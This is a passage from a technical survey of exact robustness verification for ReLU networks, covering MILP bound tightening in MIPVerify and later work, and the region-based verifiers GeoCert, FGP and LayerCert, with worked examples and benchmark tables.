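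Some encodings use one constant, $M=\max(-l,u)$, in place of both $u$ and $-l$. The upper line then becomes $(z+M)/2$, so for a neuron with limits −1 and 9, its height at $z=0$ rises from 0.9 to 4.5. Three of the four earlier MILP verifiers that Tjeng and colleagues discuss used this symmetric form, and *SART* (2026) still writes the encoding this way.

### Dropping rival classes

The program compares the correct class with the highest rival score, which is another maximum and needs its own on/off variables. Suppose rival $j$ has score $f_j$ between $l_j$ and $u_j$, and let $U_j$ be the highest upper limit among the other rivals. The maximum $m$ satisfies

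$$m\ge f_j,\qquad m\le f_j+(1-s_j)(U_j-l_j),\qquad \sum_j s_j=1,\qquad s_j\in\{0,1\}.$$

The rival with $s_j=1$ has the maximum value. For every other rival, the second constraint has no effect because its right-hand side is at least $U_j$.

The program can leave out any rival whose upper limit is no higher than another rival's lower limit. Suppose one rival scores between 3 and 7, a second between 2 and 6, and a third between −2 and 2.5. The program can leave out the third because it always scores lower than the first, so on any input where the third outscores the correct class, the first does too. The program can also leave out a rival whose upper limit is below the correct class's lower limit.

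MIPVerify eliminated an average of 6.57 of the nine rival classes at radius 0.1 on an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, but none on a network trained with a semidefinite relaxation. Because this test compares separate ranges for the scores, bounding the margin directly, as Gowal and colleagues do, could rule out more rivals.

### Progressive tightening

A linear program can find tighter limits than interval arithmetic by maximising or minimising a neuron's input over the relaxed encoding of all the earlier layers, which keeps track of how those layers' neurons depend on each other. Running two such programs for every neuron is slow. MIPVerify therefore goes through the following steps for each neuron, layer by layer:

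1. Compute the upper limit by interval arithmetic. If it is zero or less, the neuron is always off, so stop.
2. Compute the lower limit by interval arithmetic. If it is zero or more, the neuron is always on, so stop.
3. Maximise the neuron's input with a linear program, and stop if the new upper limit is zero or less.
4. Minimise it with a second linear program, and keep the best limits found.

Stopping early doesn't weaken the final program, because the equations $h=0$ and $h=z$ contain no bounds. A stable neuron's bounds may stay loose, which can loosen the interval estimates in later layers, but the linear programs there use the exact equation. The first hidden layer never needs a linear program, because its inputs are pixels that vary independently and interval arithmetic is therefore exact.

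Tjeng and colleagues suggest adding a method that falls between the two steps in speed and tightness, and name Fast-Lin as one candidate. CROWN would also fit there. The slowest option is to keep the on/off variables and solve a MILP for each neuron. This gives the exact limits if the solver finishes, and if it stops early, its best proven limit is still valid.

### What each part of MIPVerify saves

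Tjeng and colleagues tested the design by removing one part at a time. The test network was a convolutional MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained so that a linear relaxation could prove it robust. They checked whether the network was robust around each image at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1. The times are averages per image, and the last column gives the average number of nodes in the search tree.

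| Version | Build time (s) | Solve time (s) | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.91 |
| No interval step, linear programs only | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.91 |
| Limits computed over the whole input domain | 1.49 | 56.47 | 649.63 |
| One symmetric constant $M$ per neuron | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 1,279.06 |

The interval step more than halves the build time. The node count is the same with or without it, as one would expect if both versions produce equally strong integer programs. Interval arithmetic only avoids solving linear programs whose extra precision would not have helped.

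The third version computes bounds that hold for every possible image, so it can reuse them. This one-time computation took 3,593 seconds, which the table leaves out. Each image then needs about 2 seconds less build time but 56 seconds more solve time, because the bounds are not specific to the small ball around the image being verified.

The symmetric constant is by far the most damaging change, and most of the extra time goes into building the integer program. This is probably because the looser triangles in one layer leave more neurons unstable in the next, and each of those needs its own linear programs. The solver still ran out of time on 3% of the images. The three changes stand in for older MILP verifiers whose code was not public, so they give only a rough idea of how much faster MIPVerify was than those systems.

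With the full method, building the integer program takes 98% of the total time, and the solver finishes over 95% of the images without branching. Tighter bounds could therefore save at most 0.08 seconds of solve time per image. Solve time is this short largely because the training method leaves, on average, only 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs unstable. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture had 546 unstable ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image. MIPVerify reached its 1,200-second limit on some of those images, so tighter bounds could save much more solve time on that network.

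On the test network, MIPVerify found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the images in the MNIST test set, including those the network already misclassified, and proved all the other images robust. A standard attack had found errors on 4.11%, and the best earlier proof gave an upper bound of 5.82%. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, of which about 1,900 were unstable, MIPVerify took an average of 15 seconds per image. These results date from 2017 to 2019, and the computer had eight CPUs.

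Tjeng and colleagues also compared lower bounds from several relaxations, including a full linear program, with the exact radius on the two smallest of Weng and colleagues' MNIST networks. The best $\ell_\infty$ lower bound averaged less than half the exact radius. For such networks, tightening bounds with linear programs speeds up the exact search but can't replace it.

### When more tightening stops paying

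Optimisation researchers call this computation optimisation-based bound tightening (OBBT). The linear-program version relaxes the on/off variables, while the MILP version keeps them binary. The linear-program version cannot get past the barrier that Salman and colleagues described, so stabilising many more neurons requires the slower MILP version.

Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024), in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, measured how much computing time that takes. They ran 85 MNIST tasks from the verification competition, on networks with 256 ReLUs per hidden layer, and allowed 20 minutes per task. Their rolling-horizon method solves a MILP for each neuron but includes only a few of the preceding layers, and it treats the bounds at the start of that window as fixed. Each solve stops as soon as the neuron's sign is known or after 30 seconds.

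| Source of the limits | Unstable neurons | Build time (s) | Solve time (s) | Tasks settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 634 | 3.5 | 708.6 | 37 |
| CROWN | 302 | 3.5 | 345.9 | 62 |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 4.9 | 340.7 | 61 |
| MILP over all earlier layers | 102 | 121.2 | 81.1 | 79 |
| MILP over a rolling window | 102 | 90.2 | 64.7 | 80 |

Replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN halved the solve time without increasing the build time. α-CROWN made another 32 neurons stable but saved only a few seconds. The MILP methods took far longer to build but still had the lowest total times. However, Zhao and colleagues tightened each layer's neurons in parallel on 512 CPU threads. If all the threads were busy, 90 seconds of building amounts to nearly 13 hours on one thread, so the MILP methods may well be slower overall on an ordinary computer. The faster bounding methods also settled more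 tasks when the time limit was short, because the MILP methods were still building.

Depth changes the balance too. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, studied networks that steer a physical system, with six layers of ten neurons. One task was to find the largest error that such a network makes in a single step. Exact MILP limits took 5.5 seconds to compute and reduced the average solve time from 1,238 seconds with interval arithmetic to 885. Another task was to bound where the system could end up after four steps, which puts four copies of the network in a row:

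| Source of the limits | Build time (s) | Solve time (s) | Problems solved (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.03 | 996 | 76 |
| CROWN | 1.35 | 933 | 73 |
| α-CROWN | 65 | 572 | 82 |
| Linear programs | 9 | 423 | 86 |
| Linear programs with a tighter encoding | 85 | 272 | 96 |
| MILP | 1,126 | 6 | 100 |

The tighter encoding splits each neuron's inputs into four groups and adds variables for their partial sums. It has the lowest total time for a single question, about 357 seconds. The MILP bounds take 1,132 seconds in total, more than interval arithmetic, but they can be reused for several questions about the same starting region. With these averages, their total time falls below that of the tighter encoding at the fourth question. In robustness verification, bounds for one ball can likewise be reused for every rival class and every smaller radius around the same image.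 The solve times cover only the problems that every method solved, so they probably understate how much the tighter bounds help.

Linear programs may be the best default when the limits are needed only once. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) compared LP and MILP tightening on MNIST networks at radius 0.18. The LP limits were usually close to the MILP ones, and at worst about twice as large. They also gave the best verification results overall, judged by how often the solver came within 1% of the optimum in an hour. On shallow networks, a crude limit based on the largest value in the previous layer worked about as well. The MILP limits were best on the deepest networks, but the comparison favours them because it excludes build time.

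In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025), Plate, Hahn and colleagues tried linear-program tightening on 1,080 small networks with two inputs, where the task was to minimise the output. The average distance between a neuron's lower and upper limits fell by roughly half, and the share of stable neurons rose by 5.5 percentage points. On problems the solver could finish both with and without the tightening, it took 0.57 times as long with it. But the tightening let it solve few additional problems within the five-minute time limit.

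Bounds can't be tightened much in a network with one hidden layer, because interval arithmetic is already exact in that layer when the inputs vary independently. In *DCEmbed*, Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues (2026) embedded 4,913 copies of such a network, each with 64 neurons, in a planning problem. After tightening, 170,714 of the roughly 314,000 neurons still needed on/off variables, and the solution was 4.81% worse than the optimum when the three-minute limit ran out.

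Faster linear programming would make tightening worthwhile more often. The programs for different neurons can share constraints and differ only in what they maximise or minimise, so a graphics card can solve many of them together. *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (2026) develops this approach and notes that no current solver tightens every variable's bounds this way, because of the computation required.

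Removing small weights from the network also tightens the bounds. In *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, Lastrucci, Schulte and colleagues (2026) report speedups of one to four orders of magnitude. Tjeng and colleagues had seen the same effect in a network with 500 hidden neurons. Setting 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second's to zero cut the average time from 312 to 70 seconds and raised the test error only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The proof then applies to the pruned network, so that is the network that has to be used.

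### Choosing which neurons to refine

A verifier can also save time by tightening only some of the unstable neurons. RefineZono, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, starts from a fast relaxation as precise as Fast-Lin. It leaves out neurons already known to be off and ranks the others in two ways, by the distance between their bounds and by the total size of their outgoing weights. Neurons with wide bounds and large outgoing weights pass the most error on to the next layer. RefineZono adds the two ranks and tightens the bounds of each top neuron by solving a MILP with a time limit, often one second. The time limit for the next group is half the average time that the first group needed.

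When used as an exact verifier, RefineZono runs the fast relaxation first and, if that fails to prove robustness, passes the resulting bounds to a MILP. On an MNIST network with three layers of 50 neurons, RefineZono took 28 seconds per image. The same kind of MILP took 123 seconds with bounds from interval arithmetic and 35 seconds with bounds from linear programming. Singh and colleagues timed these two alternatives separately, so their results do not show how long MIPVerify's progressive combination of them would take.

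On larger networks, RefineZono is not exact, but it refines neuron bounds to prove more images robust. On a network with nine layers, most of them 200 neurons wide, computing every bound by linear programming took over 20 minutes per image. RefineZono took about 14 minutes and proved 38% of the images robust. Its starting relaxation proved 12% in under 4 seconds, and a method as precise as CROWN proved 30% in 0.9 seconds. Refinement does not always help. On a network with five layers of 100 neurons, RefineZono took 381 seconds to prove the same 53% that the CROWN-like method proved in 0.3 seconds.

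The ranking seems to matter less than one might expect. When Singh and colleagues reversed it on the nine-layer network, RefineZono failed to verify only two images that it had verified before. But the settings also let it refine all the remaining candidates, with less time for each, so the test mostly measured the effect of dividing the time differently among neurons. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) keeps on/off variables only for the selected neurons, so the choice matters more there.

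It is also unclear which layers should get the most computation. RefineZono uses MILPs in layers two to four and linear programs after that, because a MILP for a deeper neuron has more on/off variables and takes longer. Badilla and colleagues suggest the opposite order, with crude bounds in the first layers, linear programs in the middle and MILPs in the deepest layers, where bounds from faster methods are loosest. Neither study compared the two orders. A rolling window makes the second order less time-consuming, since the MILP for a deep neuron then covers only a few layers. But the window can't be too short. On one hard task, Zhao and colleagues found that a window of two layers stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers, while a window of three stabilised almost as many as the full MILP.

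## GeoCert: exploring activation regions outward from the input

GeoCert, the verifier by Jordan and colleagues, explores activation regions outward from the input and keeps everything it has already proved. A MILP verifier that tests several radii usually starts from scratch at each one.

### The search

Inside an activation region, the input to every neuron $i$ is a linear function $z_i$ of the network's input. A neuron that is on imposes $z_i\ge 0$, and one that is off imposes $z_i\le 0$. Together these inequalities describe a polytope $R$, a shape with flat sides. The face that belongs to neuron $i$ is the part of $R$ where $z_i=0$. Its distance from the input $x_0$ is the solution of a convex program:

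$$\min_{v}\ \|v-x_0\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad v\in R,\ z_i(v)=0.$$

This is a linear program for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms and a quadratic program for $\ell_2$. The margin is also linear inside $R$, so the same kind of program gives the distance to a decision boundary. GeoCert keeps faces and decision boundaries in one queue and takes out the nearest item first. It opens the region behind each face it takes out and stops when it takes out a decision boundary.

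This example uses the earlier two-input network, with margin $2-h_1-h_2$, but starts from the input $(0.6,\,0.3)$ because the origin lies on the border of all four regions. Both neurons are on at this input, so the margin in its region is $2-2x_1$. The $\ell_\infty$ distance from the input is 0.15 to the face $z_2=0$, 0.4 to the decision boundary $x_1=1$, and 0.45 to the face $z_1=0$.

GeoCert crosses $z_2=0$ first. The new region's other face is 0.6 away and its decision boundary is 0.7 away. The nearest remaining item is the first region's decision boundary, at distance 0.4, so the search stops and returns that distance as the radius. It has opened two of the four regions and solved five convex programs.

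### Why the lower bound only grows

The items leave the queue in order of distance, even though GeoCert keeps adding new ones. Suppose it has just crossed a face at distance $d$, and let $v$ be the nearest point on some face of the newly opened region. The straight line from $x_0$ to $v$ must leave the previously opened regions through a face that was in the queue when GeoCert chose the one at distance $d$. That face is at least $d$ away, and $v$ lies on it or further along the line, so the new face can't be closer than $d$.

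The opened regions therefore cover the whole ball of radius $d$, and no decision boundary lies inside it. The latest distance is a lower bound on the radius, even if the user stops the search early. In the example, the bound is 0.15 after the first crossing and 0.4 at the end.

This works efficiently because the regions form a polyhedral complex, as Jordan and colleagues prove: two regions that touch always share a whole face (possibly just an edge or a corner). The outer surface of the opened set then has at most as many flat pieces as the regions have inequalities in total. For $k$ arbitrary overlapping polytopes in $n$ dimensions, the number of pieces can grow like $k^{n-1}$, even if each polytope has only two inequalities.

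When GeoCert prioritizes regions by their distance from the input, it still has to open every region that intersects the ball around the input with the true robustness radius, and there can be exponentially many of them.

### Discarding faces with an upper bound

A region can have as many faces as the network has neurons, and solving a convex program for each face would take up most of the running time. Once a misclassified point is found at distance $U$ from the input, the search can ignore everything farther away than $U$, which allows two fast tests.

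The first test checks whether the hyperplane that contains a face, $a\cdot x=b$, reaches the part of the input space that still matters. GeoCert encloses that part in a box with limits $l$ and $u$, which can also reflect the valid range of each pixel. Interval arithmetic gives the range of $a\cdot x$ over the box. If $b$ lies outside this range, the hyperplane misses the box, and GeoCert can drop the face. The test takes time proportional to the number of inputs, far less than solving a convex program with a constraint for every neuron, so it should save time overall even if it removes only a small share of the faces.

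The second test uses bounds on the neurons' inputs over the whole ball. A stable neuron's input never reaches zero in the ball, so the neuron has no face in any region the search still needs to explore.

In the example, $U$ becomes 0.4 once GeoCert finds the first decision boundary. The hyperplane $z_1=0$ is 0.45 away, which is more than $U$, so GeoCert can skip it. In the second region, the hyperplanes of the two remaining items are 0.45 and 0.55 away, so neither needs a convex program. If GeoCert handles decision boundaries first, it solves two programs instead of five.

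The initial $U$ comes from a fast attack. It starts from several random points near the input, follows the gradient until the class changes, and then bisects the line back to the input, using only forward passes, to find a closer misclassified point. GeoCert lowers $U$ whenever it finds a closer decision boundary. This matters because attacks can return points much farther away than the nearest adversarial example. In one comparison, the nearest adversarial examples that GeoCert found were on average 31.6% closer in $\ell_2$ distance than those from the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard and much slower method.

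### Starting from the Fast-Lip bound

Ordering by distance alone makes GeoCert explore directions in which the margin is still large and no boundary can be near. Jordan and colleagues therefore add a term to the priority. Let $g_j$ be the margin against rival $j$, and let $L_j$ be a Lipschitz constant for it, meaning that $g_j$ changes by at most $L_j$ per unit of distance. The new priority of a point $v$ is

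$$\phi(v)=\|v-x_0\|_p+\min_{j}\frac{g_j(v)}{L_j}.$$

The second term is a lower bound on the remaining distance to a decision boundary. Moving a distance $t$ straight away from $x_0$ adds $t$ to the first term and lowers the second by at most $t$, so $\phi$ never decreases in that direction. The earlier argument about the queue's order therefore still holds. On a decision boundary the smallest margin is zero and $\phi$ equals the distance from $x_0$, so the first boundary to leave the queue is still the nearest one.

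At the input itself the distance is zero, which leaves

$$\phi(x_0)=\min_j\frac{g_j(x_0)}{L_j}.$$

Since $\phi$ cannot decrease as we move outward from $x_0$, every decision boundary is at least this far away. This is the Fast-Lip bound, and it is available before GeoCert crosses any face. Weng and colleagues cap the bound at the radius of the ball in which $L_j$ is valid. The cap has no effect if that radius is the distance $U$ to a real adversarial example, because some margin $g_j$ must then fall to zero within $U$, so $g_j(x_0)\le L_jU$ and the bound is already at most $U$.

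Fast-Lip computes $L_j$ from the gradient of the margin. Stable neurons contribute fixed terms to this gradient, but an unstable neuron's term is present only when the neuron is on. Fast-Lip separately finds the largest possible size of each gradient component, then takes the dual norm of these maxima. If the neurons' limits are already known, this takes about as much computation as eight forward passes.

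In the example, the two components have absolute values of at most 2 and 1, so Fast-Lip's constant is 3. The true constant is 2, because the two maxima never occur in the same region. The margin at the input is 0.8, so the search starts at 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27. The face $z_2=0$ now has priority 0.52, while the decision boundary's priority is still 0.4, so GeoCert stops without exploring the second region.

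The saving varied across trained networks. In a test with 50 images, the Lipschitz term reduced the average number of opened regions from 5.1 to 4.2 on a network with 70 hidden neurons that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, and from 25.6 to 15.3 on one with 40. For networks trained to recognise all ten digits, the average fell from 17.1 to 9.7 and from 90.3 to 27.5.

However, the term makes each face take more computation. The minimum over rivals is not convex, so GeoCert has to solve a separate program for each rival, or nine per face with ten classes. Jordan and colleagues speed up the later programs by starting them from the first one's solution. They also describe a variant with one priority per region, which for $m$ possible faces needs $m$ feasibility checks and nine optimisations instead of $9m$ optimisations. In later tests by Lim and colleagues, the term always reduced the average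 number of linear programs but made GeoCert slower on two of twelve networks.

### How GeoCert compared with a MILP

The earlier comparison of Fast-Lip, GeoCert and a MILP used 70NetBin, a network with hidden layers of 10, 50 and 10 neurons. Jordan and colleagues ran the same test on 40NetBin, which has two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and repeated both tests in the $\ell_2$ norm.

| Network and norm | Fast-Lip radius | Exact radius | Fast-Lip time (s) | GeoCert time (s) | MILP time (s) |
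|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70NetBin, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.136 | 0.191 | 0.010 | 1.300 | 0.947 |
| 40NetBin, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.132 | 0.187 | 0.007 | 4.031 | 0.689 |
| 70NetBin, $\ell_2$ | 1.289 | 1.555 | 0.010 | 4.789 | 4.030 |
| 40NetBin, $\ell_2$ | 1.319 | 1.607 | 0.013 | 21.852 | 5.831 |

The MILP was faster in all four cases, by a factor of 1.2 to 5.9. Although 40NetBin has fewer neurons than 70NetBin, GeoCert took three to five times as long on it, presumably because GeoCert had to open several times as many regions. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the Fast-Lip bound is over 80% of the exact radius, but GeoCert takes over 400 times as long to compute the exact value.

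GeoCert does better when neither method can finish. On a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, Jordan and colleagues stopped both after 300 seconds and compared the lower bounds for five images:

| Image | MILP | GeoCert | Fast-Lip (GeoCert's start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.251 | 1.782 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.356 | 1.319 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.620 | 1.501 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.499 | 1.975 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.402 | 1.871 |

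GeoCert's bound is the best every time, but the comparison favors it. The MILP tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not have reported a bound of 2.25 even if it could have proved it. On images 2 and 3, the MILP's bound is worse than the Fast-Lip bound, which takes about a hundredth of a second to compute. A MILP that started its search from the Fast-Lip bound would have been a stronger baseline. GeoCert improved on its starting value by 3 to 28% in five minutes.

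All of these networks are tiny, with 40 to 70 hidden neurons and two classes. An $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights during training may also have kept the number of regions low in 70NetBin and 40NetBin.

### Cheaper distances in later geometric verifiers

The convex programs are the obvious place to save time. Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, replace the distance to a face with the distance to the entire hyperplane that contains it:

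$$\frac{|a\cdot x_0-b|}{\|a\|_q}\ \le\ \text{distance to the face}.$$

This needs no solver, and a graphics card can compute it for many faces at once. The method, FGP for short, checks a fixed radius. It opens every region whose hyperplane comes within that radius, so it finds every region the ball reaches but may also open some it does not. In the two-input example, the second region's far face is 0.6 away, but the hyperplane containing that face is only 0.45 away.

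Decision boundaries are harder to handle. If the hyperplane of a decision boundary comes within the radius, FGP runs the network on the nearest point of that hyperplane. If the network misclassifies that point, this shows that it is not robust within the radius. Otherwise, the real boundary may still enter the ball, so FGP returns "unknown". FGP is therefore not an exact verifier, although Fromherz and colleagues note that a solver could take over the undecided cases. They found that searching the rest of the queue after an inconclusive boundary often turned up a real adversarial example and roughly halved the number of unknowns.

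The experiments used 100 images per network at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. "Settled" is the number of images that a method proved robust or not robust.

| Hidden layers × neurons | FGP median time (s) | FGP settled | FGP unknown | GeoCert median time (s) | GeoCert settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 20 | 0.012 | 95 | 4 | 10.99 | 91 |
| MNIST, 6 × 20 | 0.174 | 88 | 5 | 78.93 | 58 |
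| MNIST, 9 × 20 | 7.389 | 60 | 3 | over 120 | 20 |
| MNIST, 3 × 40 | 6.712 | 60 | 3 | over 120 | 27 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 × 200 | 0.025 | 95 | 4 | 54.85 | 59 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 × 100 | 0.057 | 93 | 7 | over 120 | 50 |

A MILP settled 67 images on the first network and none on the others. The graphics card probably accounts for part of FGP's lead, but FGP also settled far more images on every network except the smallest. The Fashion-MNIST networks (which classify pictures of clothing) are much larger than the rest but still quick to check, because their training pushed the neurons' hyperplanes away from the training images, so a ball around an image meets few regions. FGP timed out on 37 of the 100 images for a network trained without this technique, which had only 120 neurons in three layers.

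FGP is weak at finding adversarial examples, especially in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, where a hyperplane can have many nearest points and FGP tries only one. At radius 0.01, on six networks with 100 images each, it identified 14 of the 35 non-robust images. ERAN, which runs a relaxation first and calls an exact solver if that fails, reached a decision on all 600 images, but its median time was shorter than FGP's on only one network.

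A second version of FGP puts the hyperplane distances in a priority queue and returns a lower bound on the radius. On a Fashion-MNIST network with three layers of 1,000 neurons, its bound averaged 0.083 after 60 seconds, while Fast-Lin's averaged 0.021 in under two seconds. FGP averaged 0.124 on a network with four layers of 500 neurons and 0.134 on one with five, compared with 0.078 and 0.092 for Fast-Lin. An exact verifier could start from either bound, but using FGP's would save time overall only if its larger value shortened the exact search by more than a minute.

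*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses hyperplane distances for a different reason, to make a cryptographic proof feasible. The system lets a company prove how far a customer's data can change before the decision does, without revealing the network's weights. The proof has to cover every step of GeoCert's search, and covering a quadratic-program solver would take too much computation. With hyperplane distances, the customer gets a lower bound instead of the exact radius. Even so, a proof took 1.17 minutes on average for a credit-scoring model, and the networks tested had at most ten hidden neurons.

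Other verifiers also move from region to region, but not in order of distance from the input. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) lists every region of a network that controls a physical system. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) visits only the regions that meet the boundary of a safe set, and finds all such regions if the boundary is connected. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), Xu, Vaughan and colleagues search a bounded domain breadth first. This lets them check properties other than robustness, but it doesn't give a lower bound on the radius that grows during the search. They find a region's neighbours by reversing one inequality at a time and solving a linear program to check whether any point satisfies the new set of inequalities. To reduce that work, they go layer by layer, starting with the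 regions created by the first layer's neurons and then moving to the subdivisions inside each.

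## LayerCert: pruning regions and starting from a half-space

GeoCert works with full activation regions, which fix every neuron in the network as on or off. LayerCert, the verifier by Lim and colleagues, fixes the neurons one layer at a time, so it can discard a large region early, along with all the smaller regions inside it. Interval arithmetic identifies regions that are safe to discard, and CROWN lets the search start some distance from the input.

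### Regions inside regions

Every first-layer neuron receives a linear function of the input, so it cuts the input space along a hyperplane. These hyperplanes divide the space into first-layer regions. The first layer is linear inside each region, so the second layer's neurons also cut the region along hyperplanes. These cuts bend at the region's border because switching a first-layer neuron on or off changes the linear functions that neurons in every later layer receive. Each further layer subdivides the regions again, and the regions after the last hidden layer are the full activation regions.

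Xu and colleagues plotted a trained network with two inputs. The ten neurons in its first layer divide a square into 20 regions, and the five neurons in its second layer divide those into 41. If each second-layer neuron cut every first-layer region, there would be at least 120 regions, so most of these neurons leave most first-layer regions uncut.

A partial activation region fixes the activation pattern of only the first few layers. The next layer divides it into child regions, called siblings. Two siblings are neighbours if their patterns differ in a single neuron of that layer. Regions with different parents can also touch, but LayerCert moves between them through their parents instead of treating them as neighbours.

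### The search loop

The queue holds partial and full regions, each with its distance $d$ from the input and its nearest point $v$. The limit $U$ is the radius in question or, if the aim is to measure the robustness radius, the distance to a known misclassified point. The search starts with the first-layer region that contains the input, at distance 0, and repeats these steps:

1. Take the nearest region out of the queue. If its distance is at least $U$, stop and return $U$.
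2. If the region fixes every layer, compute the distance to any decision boundary inside it, and lower $U$ if that distance is smaller.
3. If some layers are still open, add the child that contains $v$ to the queue, with the same $d$ and $v$.
4. In both cases, look across each face that belongs to a neuron of the newest layer. If the sibling behind it is new, compute the distance to the face and add the sibling to the queue.

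The third step needs no convex program because the parent's nearest point lies in that child, so the child is exactly as far away as the parent.

If $U$ started as a fixed radius and the search ends without lowering it, the network is robust at that radius. Lim and colleagues prove that full regions leave the queue in order of distance, as in GeoCert, so the first boundary that the search cannot improve on is the nearest one.

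### Why LayerCert solves no more programs than GeoCert

Several siblings may lead into the same region, but LayerCert computes the distance through only one of them. To see why this is enough, let $R$ be the region just taken from the queue and $R'$ a neighbouring sibling that is at least as far away. The two differ in one inequality, so their union is convex. The line segment from the nearest point of $R$ to the nearest point of $R'$ therefore stays inside the union and crosses the shared face. Because distance is a convex function, the crossing point is no farther from the input than the nearest point of $R'$. The crossing point also lies in $R'$, so the face and $R'$ are equally far from the input.

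The argument fails for full regions with different parents, because their union need not be convex. Lim and colleagues give an example with two inputs in which the first-layer neurons receive $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a single second-layer neuron receives $h_1+h_2-1$. The input under test is $(-1,-1.25)$. The first layer divides the plane into quadrants. The second-layer neuron divides three of them in two but not the remaining one, where its input is always $-1$, so there are seven full regions.

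Nine pairs of these regions share a face, so GeoCert computes nine distances if the search covers the whole plane. GeoCert reaches the region where all three neurons are on through three faces, at straight-line distances of 2.30, 2.36 and 2.46, and only the smallest is the region's true distance. LayerCert computes six distances, three to reach the other quadrants and three to cross the second-layer cuts. The region with all three neurons on has only one sibling, which gives 2.30 directly.

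The saving grows when many full regions share a parent. For example, in a network with three layers of 20 neurons, one first-layer region might contain five second-layer regions, each with four full regions inside. GeoCert may have to consider 60 faces for each of the 20 full regions, or 1,200 in all. LayerCert considers 20 faces for the first-layer region, 100 for the five second-layer regions and 400 for the full regions, or 520 in all. LayerCert's programs are also smaller at the first two layers, with constraints for 20 neurons at the first and 40 at the second, whereas GeoCert's programs always have constraints for all 60.

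Lim and colleagues formalize this in a theorem about the basic version of LayerCert, which uses neither interval arithmetic nor CROWN. They match each convex program that LayerCert solves with a separate program that GeoCert solves, which contains all of the LayerCert program's constraints. LayerCert therefore never solves more programs than GeoCert, and its programs are never larger than their GeoCert counterparts.

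The proof starts from the fact that both methods process the same full regions. When LayerCert processes a partial region, it always adds a child at the same distance, and that child leaves the queue before the search ends. So every partial region it processes contains a full region that GeoCert also has to process. For that full region, GeoCert has a program for each neuron in the network, including the neurons that LayerCert handled at the earlier layer.

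The theorem requires both methods to order their queues by the same convex distance, which excludes GeoCert's Lipschitz variant because its priority is not convex. The radius must also not equal the distance of any region, since LayerCert might then process a partial region and stop before reaching its child. A second theorem covers the case where both methods first remove constraints whose hyperplanes miss the ball of radius $U$. It also assumes that they process full regions in the same order.

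### Discarding regions with interval arithmetic

Before LayerCert adds a child in step 3, it can test whether the partial region may contain a decision boundary within distance $U$. It runs interval arithmetic over the ball of radius $U$ and uses the neuron states that the region has already fixed. If a neuron's input has limits $l$ and $u$, the version of the test that Lim and colleagues published gives its output these limits:

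$$h\in\begin{cases}[0,0] & \text{if the region fixes the neuron as off},\\ [\max(0,l),\ \max(0,u)] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the resulting lower bound on the margin is positive, no decision boundary lies in the part of the region that the ball covers. LayerCert then discards the region without creating its descendants. In the 60-neuron example, discarding the first-layer region avoids considering up to 500 faces at the next two layers, as well as the decision boundaries in 20 full regions.

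LayerCert still applies step 4 to a discarded region. It ignores the region's interior but has to look across its faces, because the only route to some of its siblings may lead through it. The test therefore saves work at later layers but not at the current one.

All the extra precision comes from neurons fixed as off. Fixing a neuron as on doesn't change its output interval, because the ReLU already raises a negative lower limit to zero. So in a region where every fixed neuron is on, the test gives the same bound as interval arithmetic over the whole ball.

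The two-input network with margin $2-h_1-h_2$ shows this. It has only one hidden layer, so its four regions are already full, but we can treat them as partial by imagining another layer that passes $h_1$ and $h_2$ on unchanged. We check robustness at radius 0.8 around the origin, where the four regions meet. Within that radius, both neurons' inputs lie between −1.6 and 1.6.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Where | Interval bound on the margin | Result |
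|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | $x_1\le-\lvert x_2\rvert$ | 2 | discard |
| on | off | $x_2\ge\lvert x_1\rvert$ | 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 | discard |
| off | on | $x_2\le-\lvert x_1\rvert$ | 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 | discard |
| on | on | $x_1\ge\lvert x_2\rvert$ | 2 − 3.2 = −1.2 | keep |

Interval arithmetic could not prove robustness at 0.8 for the whole ball, but it can discard three of the four regions. The last region also contains no decision boundary within the ball, because the exact margin there is $2-2x_1$, which is at least 0.4. Interval arithmetic cannot show this because it does not use the region's shape.

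The test takes little computation, and all regions share the same first-layer limits until $U$ changes. Whenever the search finds a closer decision boundary, $U$ falls, which shrinks the ball and tightens later tests.

### Starting from CROWN's half-space

CROWN produces a linear function $g(v)=Av+c$ that is never larger than the margin anywhere in the ball of radius $U$. At a decision boundary the margin is zero, so $g$ must be zero or negative there. Every decision boundary in the ball therefore lies in the half-space

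$$M=\{v:\ g(v)\le 0\}.$$

If $g$ is positive at the input $x_0$, the distance to this half-space is

$$d_0=\frac{g(x_0)}{\|A\|_q},$$

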